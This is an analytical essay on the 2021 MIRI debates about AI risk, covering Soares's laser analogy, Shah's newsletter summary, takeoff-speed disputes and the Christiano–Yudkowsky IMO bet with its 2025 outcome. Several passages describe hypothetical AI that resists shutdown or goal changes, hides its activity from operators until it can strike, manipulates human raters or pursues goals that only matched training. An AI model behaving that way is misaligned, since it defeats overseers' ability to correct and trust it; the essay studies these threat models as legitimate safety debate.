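One of Yudkowsky's corrections to Ngo's summary also removed his plainest admission that he might be unable to explain himself. On 8 September he had considered whether somebody could build an AI that designs nanomachines superbly but isn't superhuman at manipulating people. He said that this was perhaps possible, but not by default, and added, "Can I explain how I know that? I'm really not sure I can", because when he explained one example, the listener didn't draw out the general idea and apply it to the next. Ngo quoted the line in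 his summary. Yudkowsky objected that a long attempt to explain had followed it, and that without the attempt the line gave a false picture of how hard he would try. He thought Ngo was probably right to leave the attempt out and that the line should therefore go too, so Ngo deleted it.

The objection was fair, because Yudkowsky had spent hours trying to explain, though he explained little immediately after the line. He compared the question to asking how he could have known in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to work out how proteins fold, and admitted that the protein case had been easier to predict. He gave his actual reasons, which were about human evolution, a few minutes earlier and again a few minutes later. The corrected summary includes his conclusion but omits his doubt that he could explain how he knew it.

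Predicting what someone will say about a new question is a harder test than restating what they have already said. Yudkowsky gave Ngo such a test on 5 September, asking him to guess why solving scientific problems seemed so much thornier to Yudkowsky than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific solution, whereas a machine can check a proof, and Yudkowsky said that this was one factor. Ngo then suggested that science needs a lot of knowledge about the real world, which Yudkowsky accepted as a way of putting his second factor. Ngo did not name the third, which was that a scientist has to plan experiments. Finding two of the three factors is a good result for someone said to lack the concept, though a clever sceptic might have done as well without it. When Yudkowsky asked him a similar question about planning systems three days later, Ngo's guess was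 not the answer Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky never restated Ngo's position in return. When Ngo asked him for a summary of it on 5 September, he wasn't sure he could give one without making a straw man. On 14 September, in the second Ngo and Yudkowsky log, Soares suggested that each of them paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, though Ngo had told him a few minutes earlier that he wasn't recommending helplessness. They took a short break and changed the subject. If Ngo's slips count as evidence that he hadn't understood Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's reluctance should also count as some evidence that he hadn't understood Ngo.

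### Soares's laser

On 12 September Soares wrote long notes on the argument, because he wasn't convinced that some of Yudkowsky's points had reached Ngo. He wasn't trying to win Ngo over. He wanted Ngo to see the shape of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Saving the world from AGI looks very hard. If a few simple actions were enough, people could start today. It will probably take a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes.
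2. A plan that can do this has to work in many different circumstances, so it must include ways of noticing that it has gone off course and getting back on.
3. Its actions also have to help each other. A plan that runs the losing trading loop with apples and oranges is tripping over its own feet.
4. A plan can do all of this well whatever outcome it is aimed at, including a terrible one.
5. From the point of view of the plan's target, people who try to shut the AI down or change its aim are one more thing pushing it off course. By default, a plan that is good at coping with obstacles will cope with them too.

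Soares's example of a self-correcting plan is a plan to become rich and admired by founding a start-up. An ordinary business plan may fail as soon as a strong competitor appears. A plan that succeeded almost every time would need general methods for spotting competitors, working out their psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Like Yudkowsky, Soares found such a plan scary regardless of where it came from. The plan could be a fixed document, an AI that keeps replanning, or a group of people and an AI who replan together.

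Soares extended Yudkowsky's comparison of coherent reasoning to a laser to cover the whole alignment problem. In his version, a beam that has to hit a small, distant target must refocus when it meets fog and turn back on course when it meets a mirror. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. The AI's developers therefore want a beam that overcomes every kind of fog and mirror except their own, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object to ask for.

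Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY". He said that it certainly conveyed to him why corrigibility is unnatural for a powerful planner, but that he already knew why. His approval therefore shows that Soares had restated the view faithfully, not that the comparison would teach it to anyone else. Soares had asked Ngo for a paraphrase in his own words to find out whether the view had got across, but the log doesn't contain one.

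The notes still make the argument much easier to attack, because a reader can point to the step that looks weak. I expect step 5 is the one most engineers would question. A thermostat corrects for an open window but does nothing about a person who switches it off, because its designers built it to correct for only one kind of disturbance. Soares could answer that a plan for changing history can't come with a complete list of disturbances, so it needs a general ability to deal with obstacles, and that this ability will cover people unless somebody knows how to make an exception. He allowed that a designer with enough mastery of minds could make one. The dispute is then about how much generality the task needs, which a reader can understand without special insight.

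Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument, and perhaps agreed with most of it, but did not accept the claim that only laser-like plans are strong enough to save the world. He imagined Ngo pointing to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold as signs that people could get by with AI that relies on large numbers of shallow patterns. Soares expected a "phase shift", before which AI could neither save the world nor destroy it. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him and that he might be surprised again.

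On 14 September Ngo put the point more sharply, suggesting that Yudkowsky was confident humanity wouldn't pass slowly through a period of half-capable AI. Much of Ngo's own hope lay in that period, when people could learn how to do alignment in practice. Yudkowsky answered that such a period was "allowed", and that he wouldn't get to yell at reality if it happened. He offered a task that he thought AI couldn't do without the world ending: make two strawberries that are identical at the level of cells, but not molecules, and put them on a plate. He expected a laser-like system to be the first to manage it. Ngo called this useful and a pretty reasonable bar. The exchange identified their disagreement better than the hour they had spent on predictions that day, and Ngo didn't have to grasp Yudkowsky's concept first.

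At the end of that session, Ngo said that he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He thought this might be mostly because he hadn't taken the time to internalise them. He expected to move towards them after thinking about them longer, though probably not most of the way.

In closing remarks dated 12 November, Ngo said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of that came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, which anyone can follow without exercises. He didn't find the core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he didn't think they were compelling enough to justify relying on them so heavily. He expected more debate to run into the same underlying differences. He thought the best way forward was to inhabit Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to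 derive its conclusions afresh and explain them in new ways. This is close to Yudkowsky's own view that argument alone wouldn't convey the understanding.

### Shah's draft summary

Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised research in the field. On 6 November he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate and asked them to check it. The log of Shah and Yudkowsky contains the draft and the replies. In Shah's version of Yudkowsky's argument, developers will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or helps somebody carry out a pivotal act. Either outcome requires plans with a huge effect on the world, and consequentialist reasoning is the simplest way to produce them. Developers select AI systems for doing impressive things, so they will eventually get this kind of reasoning. But selecting for impressive results doesn't determine what the plans aim at,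 and most aims give an AI reasons to survive and gain power. None of the proposed remedies seems to prevent this.

Yudkowsky's comments to Shah resembled those he had made to Ngo. He asked Shah not to call the argument his main one, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had also written that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals". Yudkowsky preferred to say that one should expect catastrophe by default, because he didn't want to rule out other kinds of solution.

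Shah agreed to the first change but asked what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's pessimism. It might be one of several independent reasons, so that losing it would make almost no difference. It might be the main reason after all, with some points emphasised for Ngo. Or Yudkowsky might hardly think about it. Shah said that knowing this would help him and probably his readers. The rules for summarising had left the same question open, and the log contains no answer.

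Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the word "plausible". Shah restated Yudkowsky's view as being that it was plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI could do better alignment research than people without being dangerous. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible, because the work is dangerous however the AI does it. Shah replied that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called something like this one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". But Yudkowsky had said that about an AI that only designs nanomachines. Shah had conflated that proposal with using an AI for alignment research, which Yudkowsky had told Ngo from the start was a much worse task to give an AI.

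Shah also misdescribed Ngo. In the draft, Shah wrote that Ngo had suggested narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out its helpful plans and not its harmful ones. Ngo said that he didn't endorse this, and that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world. Ngo had never said that his views were especially hard to convey. Summarisers make mistakes about ordinary positions too, so a mistake about Yudkowsky's position isn't much evidence that it is unusually deep.

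In the opinion he planned to publish with the summary, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major thing to fear, that high-impact plans need it, and that people will end up building AI that has it. He gave three reasons for still being more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

- Many safety measures don't solve the problem but do raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. If an AI only describes its plans, for example, a plan that kills everyone has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice. Such measures might hold until AI is capable enough for a pivotal act.
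- Consequentialist reasoning is frightening only if it is aimed at a bad goal. Shah thought there was a real chance that it would be aimed at a good enough one without much effort.
- He expected people to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

Shah accepted the point about consequentialism where Yudkowsky thought others got stuck, but still disagreed with him about what follows from it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people disagree with Yudkowsky because they can't grasp consequentialism.

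### Whether optimism depends on vagueness

Yudkowsky's other explanation for optimists like Shah was that their plans sound good only while they stay abstract, a charge he made at the start of the 6 November conversation. He thought that thinking in concrete cases was a dying skill. He recalled Feynman's story about a class in which a professor kept using the phrase "essential object". Feynman asked whether a brick was one, and everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what that would mean.

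He then challenged Shah to describe how a safely narrow AI could help with alignment research. He predicted that people would fail to engage with the question and say something abstract instead.

Shah said that the suspicion was reasonable in general but that he had enough evidence from his own experience to reject it in his case. He gave three examples of what an AI assistant could do. It could inspect another neural network, run experiments on it and give its parts names that people understand. It could rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that would make the network do something people would rate as bad, which developers could then train on or use as a test. He thought an AI could be very good at connecting a network's inner workings to human concepts without being very general.

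Yudkowsky replied that he had thought of many such ideas himself. If the usual 5% of them worked, testing sixty would yield three successes, and he didn't expect that to be enough. He said better tools for reading networks would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way of making it stop. Shah pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the system. Yudkowsky said that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean brilliant but deadly machines that hand over the solution, safe but useless help with reading the literature, or clever tricks for understanding networks, which had always been the plan. Shah said he meant the tricks. He agreed that the distinction was useful and found it revealing that this wasn't the crux.

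Yudkowsky had predicted that optimists would lose their optimism once they got into concrete detail. Shah gave the detail and stayed optimistic, so the criticism didn't fit him. Yudkowsky could still say that Shah's examples were too weak to save the world, but that would be a disagreement about how hard alignment is rather than a criticism of how optimists think.

Shah also said that stories of doom seemed just as vague to him about how people would build the superintelligence and why its goals would be bad enough to cause extinction. Yudkowsky replied that he had a boundless supply of concrete detail, and gave an example that started from MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In his example, developers scale up something like MuZero and train it on every video game, huge amounts of text and tasks with robots. While they argue over whether to let it trade stocks, it begins talking to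 people and trying to manipulate them. It has noticed that some of its problems involve the humans who generate text, and it plans around them much as it planned around the enemies in *Super Mario Bros*.

Shah accepted that something like this would happen eventually, but he wanted to know why training wouldn't give the system an acceptable goal. He imagined an AI that learns to reply to messages while people rate its answers and it is still too weak to fool them. He saw no particular reason why its good behaviour should carry over to designing nanomachines, but no strong reason why it shouldn't. Yudkowsky expected its ability to carry over but not its corrigibility. Shah replied, using Yudkowsky's own example, that nobody would accept that training a robot only on blue cars guarantees that it will drive red ones badly.

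On 13 November, Shah pressed Yudkowsky to say which bad goal the scaled-up MuZero would have. Yudkowsky gave what he called the obvious abstract guess, that it would be something that had correlated reasonably well with high scores in training. He compared predicting the goal to predicting humans from the pressures of natural selection without having seen one, and offered to make up "weird false specifics". Shah agreed that people might be unable to tell good concrete stories here and still be in danger. That seems right, but it applies to both sides. Yudkowsky's account was vivid about what a hostile AI would do and became abstract at the step Shah doubted.

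### A passable restatement

Yudkowsky had asked on 6 November whether Shah had read the passage about the laser. Shah had, and disagreed with it. He thought it treated corrigibility as something the makers impose on a system that already has a goal, when they might instead give the system a goal that was itself corrigible. It then became clear that Shah was using "corrigibility" to talk about an AI finding out what people want, while Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, was talking about surviving the mistakes people make when they build an AI.

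Soares's notes had also misled Shah, or at least hadn't kept him from misunderstanding the claim that the danger is in the plan. He had taken it to mean that any plan capable of producing nanomachines is dangerous, whoever makes it. On 7 November he asked whether a more intelligent version of himself or Yudkowsky could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation while still letting the aliens correct it. Soares said that he could but wouldn't want to. Shah concluded that the planner's motives mattered after all. As he now understood it, the point was that reading a plan won't protect you from a hostile superintelligence, because it will choose one that looks good to you. These were real misunderstandings, and he and Soares cleared them up within about a day by asking each other questions.

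Soares then gave Shah a formal paraphrase test. Shah had to say which problems MIRI thought would remain if developers, to avoid writing down human values by hand, wanted an AI to work out what people really want and pursue that. He took about a quarter of an hour. The main problem, he wrote, is getting the AI to care about this aim at all. Developers can't train on it directly, and even if they could, the AI might learn to want something else that matched the aim during training but differed from it later, for instance when the AI was building nanomachines. He added that the problem is harder because nobody can read the inside of a neural network, companies are racing each other, people probably won't understand the danger, and there will be little time. Soares judged this "Passable", but said it left out that the AI will tend to kill you on the first real try if you get it wrong.

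Yudkowsky didn't grade the answer, and he could reply that passing a paraphrase test doesn't prove that a critic sees what he sees. Feynman's students could also repeat what their teachers had told them without recognising it in sunlight on water. But if a bad paraphrase shows that a critic misunderstands Yudkowsky, and a good one doesn't show that the critic understands him, the test can only count against his critics. Disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding once a critic can paraphrase him well.

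Soon after passing, Shah said he was still confused by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. He agreed with each piece of the argument that guaranteeing safety would require solving this or that problem, but not that people were almost certainly dead without a solution. He said an uncharitable critic might suspect them of assuming that the worst will happen unless somebody proves otherwise.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets, which explode because the forces in them are large compared with the strength of the materials, not because their designers did something unusually wrong. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, it seldom works better than they expected. He argued that people usually start hard projects hopeful and become pessimistic when the projects fail, but the first failure with AGI would kill everyone, so people should become pessimistic in advance. He couldn't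 understand why so few did. He said that if people couldn't see what kind of story they were in, he didn't know how to change them "by talking at them".

In September he had said something similar about consequentialism. By November Shah had grasped that idea, and what Yudkowsky couldn't convey was now a sense of how badly hard projects go. That sense is easier to examine than an insight into intelligence, because other fields have records of their failures. But Soares observed that people might reasonably doubt that alignment was such a project, since plenty of things work out easily and nobody talks about them. Shah suggested that Yudkowsky's confidence might come from a more specific belief, that work on weaker AI, which people can still control, would teach them almost nothing about a superintelligence. Shah mostly disagreed with that belief. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach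 something, but that finding out a problem is harder than you hoped doesn't give you the solution.

On 13 November Shah complained that part of the argument was circular. When he asked why an AI would have bad goals, Yudkowsky and Soares often explained how a capable AI with bad goals would kill people. He listed four better answers he could think of, without saying that he agreed with them: only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good; the feedback people give in training will be slightly wrong, and small errors may be fatal; an AI with bad goals may behave well until it is strong enough not to; and humans don't pursue what natural selection selected them for. He asked whether these were Yudkowsky's reasons or whether they left out something in the "deep patterns".

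Yudkowsky had run out of energy that day, but he returned to the question later because he didn't want the series to stop there. He gave two large classes of reasons. First, he argued that training produces goals that merely coincide with the intended one during training. Humans, for example, build Moon rockets without trying to maximise their genetic fitness. Second, he argued that people's ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn to manipulate the raters. Both reasons were already on Shah's list, but Yudkowsky explained them in more detail.

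## Christiano's search for bets

Ngo had asked for predictions that had already come true. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name any event in the next few years to which they would assign different odds, so that later readers could see who had predicted better. They could do this without Yudkowsky first getting Christiano to understand consequentialism. The search ran from September into November 2021 and produced one well-known bet, about a mathematics competition for school pupils.

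### A takeoff measured in doublings

Christiano set out his view of takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He expects AI to become useful gradually in one field after another. Coding assistants, for example, will be poor at first, then slightly better, and will eventually match human output. Investors will notice, and by the time anyone can build an overwhelming AI, companies will have spent trillions of dollars on closely related technology and found most of the easy improvements.

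Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). The world economy now grows at 3–4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years, so a "slow" takeoff would be an obvious and unprecedented boom.

He pictures AI research speeding up in the same way. Once AI makes the whole field twice as productive, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into two years:

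12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI progress to be frighteningly fast at the end, but they disagree about whether a visible run-up comes first. Christiano expects one because, if some prototype could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

### Yudkowsky's commentary on "Takeoff Speeds"

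After Ngo asked for his reaction to the essay, Yudkowsky read it on 14 September and typed his objections into Discord as he went. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce the commentary and the debate that followed that night. Yudkowsky forecast that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

He mainly objected to an inference he thought Christiano kept making, from "there will be an earlier AI with nearly all the same technology" to "that AI will have a good part of the impact". He accepted the first statement but denied that the second follows from it. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but they don't build spacecraft that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

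He also used the example of a nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces on average k neutrons in the next generation. The difference between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 looks trivial, but after 10,000 generations it has become enormous:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005 and 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

The first pile has died out and the second has multiplied its neutrons 22,000 times. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would behave like this. He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it, but perhaps by only a month or an hour, whereas Christiano's view requires a gap of years. The arithmetic shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but it doesn't show how long developers will take to get from 0.999 to 1.001, which is what Christiano cares about.

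Yudkowsky also saw thresholds outside the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will behave, he thought, because its operators would otherwise catch it, but one that can hide everything will strike. He saw regulation as another threshold, and as one reason to expect AI to have little economic effect before the end. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it.

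Yudkowsky thought gradualists treat smooth progress as the default and then only have to find something wrong with each counterexample. He suggested imagining an opposite essay that treats sudden takeoff as the default. He thought steady progress was typical of crowded industries such as chipmaking, where everybody knows which way to go, whereas the Wright brothers' plane and the first atomic pile came from areas where few people were investing. He allowed that AGI might come from a crowded area, but thought Christiano would have to explain how he knew it would.

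Yudkowsky wrote that reality doesn't work the way such essays imagine, and that the experience that rules them out consists of intuitive generalisations "which I do not know how to convey". He said that people nodded along to Hanson in 2008, were surprised by AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) and GPT-3, and then nodded along to the next essay. He had tried to teach them to stop and had failed. But he also admitted that, for one section of the essay, he couldn't pass the paraphrase test for its author and had no idea where the argument was heading. That makes it harder to treat the nodding as proof that only his readers were missing something.

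### Two theories that each looked too loose

Christiano joined the chat at 10:15 that night. He said that if Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015–2020, they had been more wrong than right, and he asked for bets about 2025. He said Yudkowsky must be making some kind of prediction if he was going to say that people with Christiano's "dumb views" kept being caught unprepared.

Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Christiano. He began calling Christiano's view "the Prophecy" because he thought its conditions could easily be met in ways that didn't support its conclusion. Christiano had said that AI would double the speed of AI research before the end. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program laid out a new chip, and people with that chip wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said the entire field had to move twice as fast, with all its real bottlenecks.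 Yudkowsky answered that the condition could then never be met if human gatekeepers became the main bottleneck. Christiano agreed, and said that in that case he would have been wrong.

Christiano was similarly clear about other evidence that would count against his view. He said his prediction would also be wrong if an AI was rebuilding the solar system in 2025, and that a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. He was vaguer about what "AGI technology" covers, and Yudkowsky was right to press him on it. If the world-ending system only has to belong to some class of technology that earns trillions, almost any system will qualify.

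Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to bet on Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that it would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and that its value would roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. He said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a threshold with one of their forecasts above it and the other below, since he doubted that a commercial flop would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

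A forecaster can still bet when he is very uncertain. If he expects more surprises than his opponent, he can put higher odds on big jumps and big failures, and he will beat a confident gradualist if enough of them happen. Yudkowsky had such a view but was reluctant to put numbers on it. He said that the future is notoriously hard to predict, and that his more confident beliefs were about what happens after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere".

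By midnight, Christiano had learned mainly that Yudkowsky expected someone to come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but not with one that earned a fortune. Yudkowsky thought regulation would block the profitable AI but not the world-ending one. That removed most of the disagreements they could have measured in money. Christiano said he could accept a dispute with no consequences observable in advance, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim credit for his worldview's great predictions.

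### Shulman's factories and Cotra's question

A week later, others tried to find where the two views differed. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman argued sector by sector against the claim that regulation would keep AI out of the economy. Robot factories are legal, and manufacturers can build them in friendly countries. Amazon's warehouses are limited by a lack of good robotics software, not by permits. Software development, an industry worth nearly half a trillion dollars in the United States, is almost unregulated. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can relay an AI's advice.

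Yudkowsky replied that the same style of reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have predicted that some country would rush to build vaccine factories and sell doses before American regulators had approved them. He thought Shulman had listed favorable factors without saying how much disaster to allow for. Shulman answered that past growth figures already include a normal amount of human stupidity, and that AI would be a huge boost even after the usual discount. He also said that he had lost an even bet that the United States would control the pandemic, and won one that vaccines would arrive historically fast. I think Shulman's argument is stronger because he explained how his estimate accounts for disasters, while Yudkowsky's example came from an industry that Shulman placed among the most regulated tenth.

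Yudkowsky asked how independently Shulman, Christiano and Open Philanthropy had reached their opinions. Cotra answered that little of Open Philanthropy's thinking was independent of Shulman, whom she called "the source of all opinions". Shulman said he had worked out the economics himself and that Christiano had found parts of the argument about brain evolution on his own. Their agreement should therefore count as fewer than three independent opinions.

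Yudkowsky also asked what would make Shulman think, "oh no I'm in the Eliezerverse". Shulman named a sharp kink in the curves that track AI's errors on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. The kink would have to come from a single discovery with a much bigger effect than transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view, but he wouldn't predict it for the next three years.

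On 22 September Shah suggested that the two sides agreed about nearly everything up to the moment when Yudkowsky expects some key ability to go from absent to present. If so, no bet between them could pay out before the world was ending. Cotra then asked why that moment should be in the future. Yudkowsky had clarified that the innovation he saw in evolution came somewhere between dinosaurs and the first birds or primates whose brains scaled well, long before humans. Cotra suggested that the matching step in AI might have been the invention of neural networks in the 1960s, or of the standard way of training them in the 1980s. She also wasn't sure they disagreed if he would count something like transformers as the big innovation, because forecasts based on past software progress already allow for more inventions of that size.

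### The offer to bet on anything

When MIRI published the September debate in November, Christiano wrote in the comments that he was willing to bet Yudkowsky on any topic of Yudkowsky's choice related to AI, science or technology. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if their forecasts turned out about equally good where they differed. For now, he wrote, Yudkowsky's view seemed to lead to bad predictions about lots of everyday events. He thought GPT-3 had been much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, but that both of them could go on saying such things forever unless they wrote their forecasts down.

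Yudkowsky thought the basic obstacle to finding a bet was that he expected business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the growth ended the world. Both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. They also followed different things. Yudkowsky, for example, cared little about how much people invested in Intel. He suggested that Christiano publish his own forecast for the next five years and take the credit if it came true.

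Christiano answered that this wouldn't settle a disagreement about how often crazy things happen. He proposed that they collect about five possible surprises, each of which Yudkowsky would give a 20% chance and Christiano 5%. If none of the five happened, and they were independent, the evidence would favour Christiano by

(0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4 to 1

If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. They never put such a batch together.

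Yudkowsky made a valid point about the trends gradualists like to extrapolate. Researchers could predict fairly well how accurately a larger language model would guess the next word, but they couldn't use this to predict when a model would start to write working programs. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, and they can't predict that from a smooth curve of brain size over the last million years. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky named. This largely answers the objection, since his offer was never limited to next-word accuracy.

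The bet arose almost by accident in this thread, when Yudkowsky asked whether there was anything Christiano thought theorem-proving AI shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano named a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which he thought was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI managed it in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, then 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. After another commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% for 2025, Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

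### The terms and the result

Christiano (2022) wrote up the terms in February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest had to win gold on that year's problems, under the contest's time limits. No money was at stake. By then he had raised his probability of an AI win to 8%, after looking at past papers and seeing how often four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He made a separate forecast about the hardest problem, usually number 6, with a rule for switching to number 3 when 6 was of an easier type.

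| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Two systems scored 35 out of 42, the gold threshold |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | Neither system solved it |

Christiano had competed in the IMO in 2008, and he later attributed his first, more extreme numbers to people's habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in their own field. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest commented on his post, arguing that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. The reader thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving the combinatorics problem at the end.

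Yudkowsky stressed in the same comments that he had first named several predictions that seemed likelier in "Paul's universe". These were ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the economy doubling within four years before the end, and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and expected the training run only after people had faced the dangers of AI. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet early unless the world was visibly about to end, and they didn't make the bet.

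DeepMind's AI reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO with 28 points, after experts had translated the problems into formal languages and the computers had run for two to three days. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour sessions. IMO coordinators marked the answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, after three former medallists graded its model's proofs. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reprints the company's statement that the model used no tools or internet and produced no solution to problem 6.

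The IMO vouched for DeepMind's answers, but Dolinar told the press that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies had used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. This doesn't affect the bet much, because Christiano had written before the contest that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He wrote this on the page for Manifold's play-money market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Manifold settled the market as a yes on 9 December, and a reader reported under Christiano's post that he had confirmed it.

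### What one win is worth

Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky, as a forecaster of this kind of event, by

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 67%

If no AI had won gold, the same observer would have moved to 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.84) ≈ 52% in Christiano's favour. Christiano likewise described the stakes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. The stakes are uneven because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have been only weak evidence for Christiano. The unsolved problem 6 counts modestly in Christiano's favour, but nobody can compare their forecasts on it because Yudkowsky gave no number.

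Even 67% is too high if the question is whose picture of AI is better. One reader objected that an observer should shift the odds by a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano basically agreed. Say there is a one-in-four chance that the 16% and the 8% really came from the two men's models of AI, and that otherwise either model would have given about 12%. The models' probabilities are then

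Yudkowsky: 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12% = 13%

Christiano: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12% = 11%

and the observer should go from 50% to 13 ÷ (13 + 11) ≈ 54%. The one in four is a guess, but it is hard to defend a high figure when Yudkowsky arrived at 16% by doubling what Metaculus said. He described it that way himself. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, without any special insight into intelligence.

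The result does bear on takeoff. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, with smaller shifts if the hardest problems remained unsolved. Just before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals reveal little about progress in AI's abilities because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. That may be fair for one exam, but AI went far beyond Olympiad mathematics over the next year.

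The bet provides almost no evidence about alignment. When Christiano posted the terms, he pointed out that it was mostly a test of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky seemed hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Yudkowsky's hard-to-transmit understanding concerns what a powerful AI will steer towards and whether people can correct it. Winning a gold medal doesn't show whether a system has goals beyond the exam, or what it would do with a shutdown button. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a powerful theorem-prover might not be dangerous in the way he feared. He and Christiano could both have been certain of the gold medal in 2021 and still have disagreed just as much about whether humanity would survive.

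## Forecasts about AI made in the conversations and what happened

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had few advance predictions, but the logs of their conversations contain many remarks that can be checked against later events. Most were asides, and both men hedged them. The table compares eight of the remarks with the situation in early December 2026.

| Forecast from 2021 | Hedge | By December 2026 |
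|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: adding layers to GPT-3's design won't by itself give AGI | "Current suspicion"; could be wrong | Untested, because developers also changed the training |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-5 won't write correct new science papers | "Largely"; assumed GPT-3's design | GPT-5.5 helped to find a new proof, but it isn't that design |
| Yudkowsky: AGI kills everyone before self-driving cars reach the market | Softened to a "very tentative" guess | Wrong for taxi rides |
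| Yudkowsky: humanlike AI companions come early | "Would not be surprised" | Right |
| Yudkowsky: world output stays on trend until the end | Not "Confident", later firmer | Right so far |
| Ngo: mathematics, like Go, can be done by shallow means | Would need new techniques | AI proves famous conjectures; "shallow" is in dispute |
| Ngo: a theorem prover could far exceed humans without real-world goals | An "intuition" | Partly borne out, by a different kind of system |
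| Ngo: early agents may reason well but lose the thread over weeks | One possible story | Roughly right, but changing fast |

### GPT-3 with more layers

GPT-3 came from building a bigger network of the same kind and training it for longer, an approach Yudkowsky called "Stack More Layers". He doubted that this would lead to AGI, partly because in 2021 GPT-3 had no setting that made it think harder, whereas MuZero plays better when it is set to search further ahead. He expected the system that kills everyone to be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody turns up a setting.

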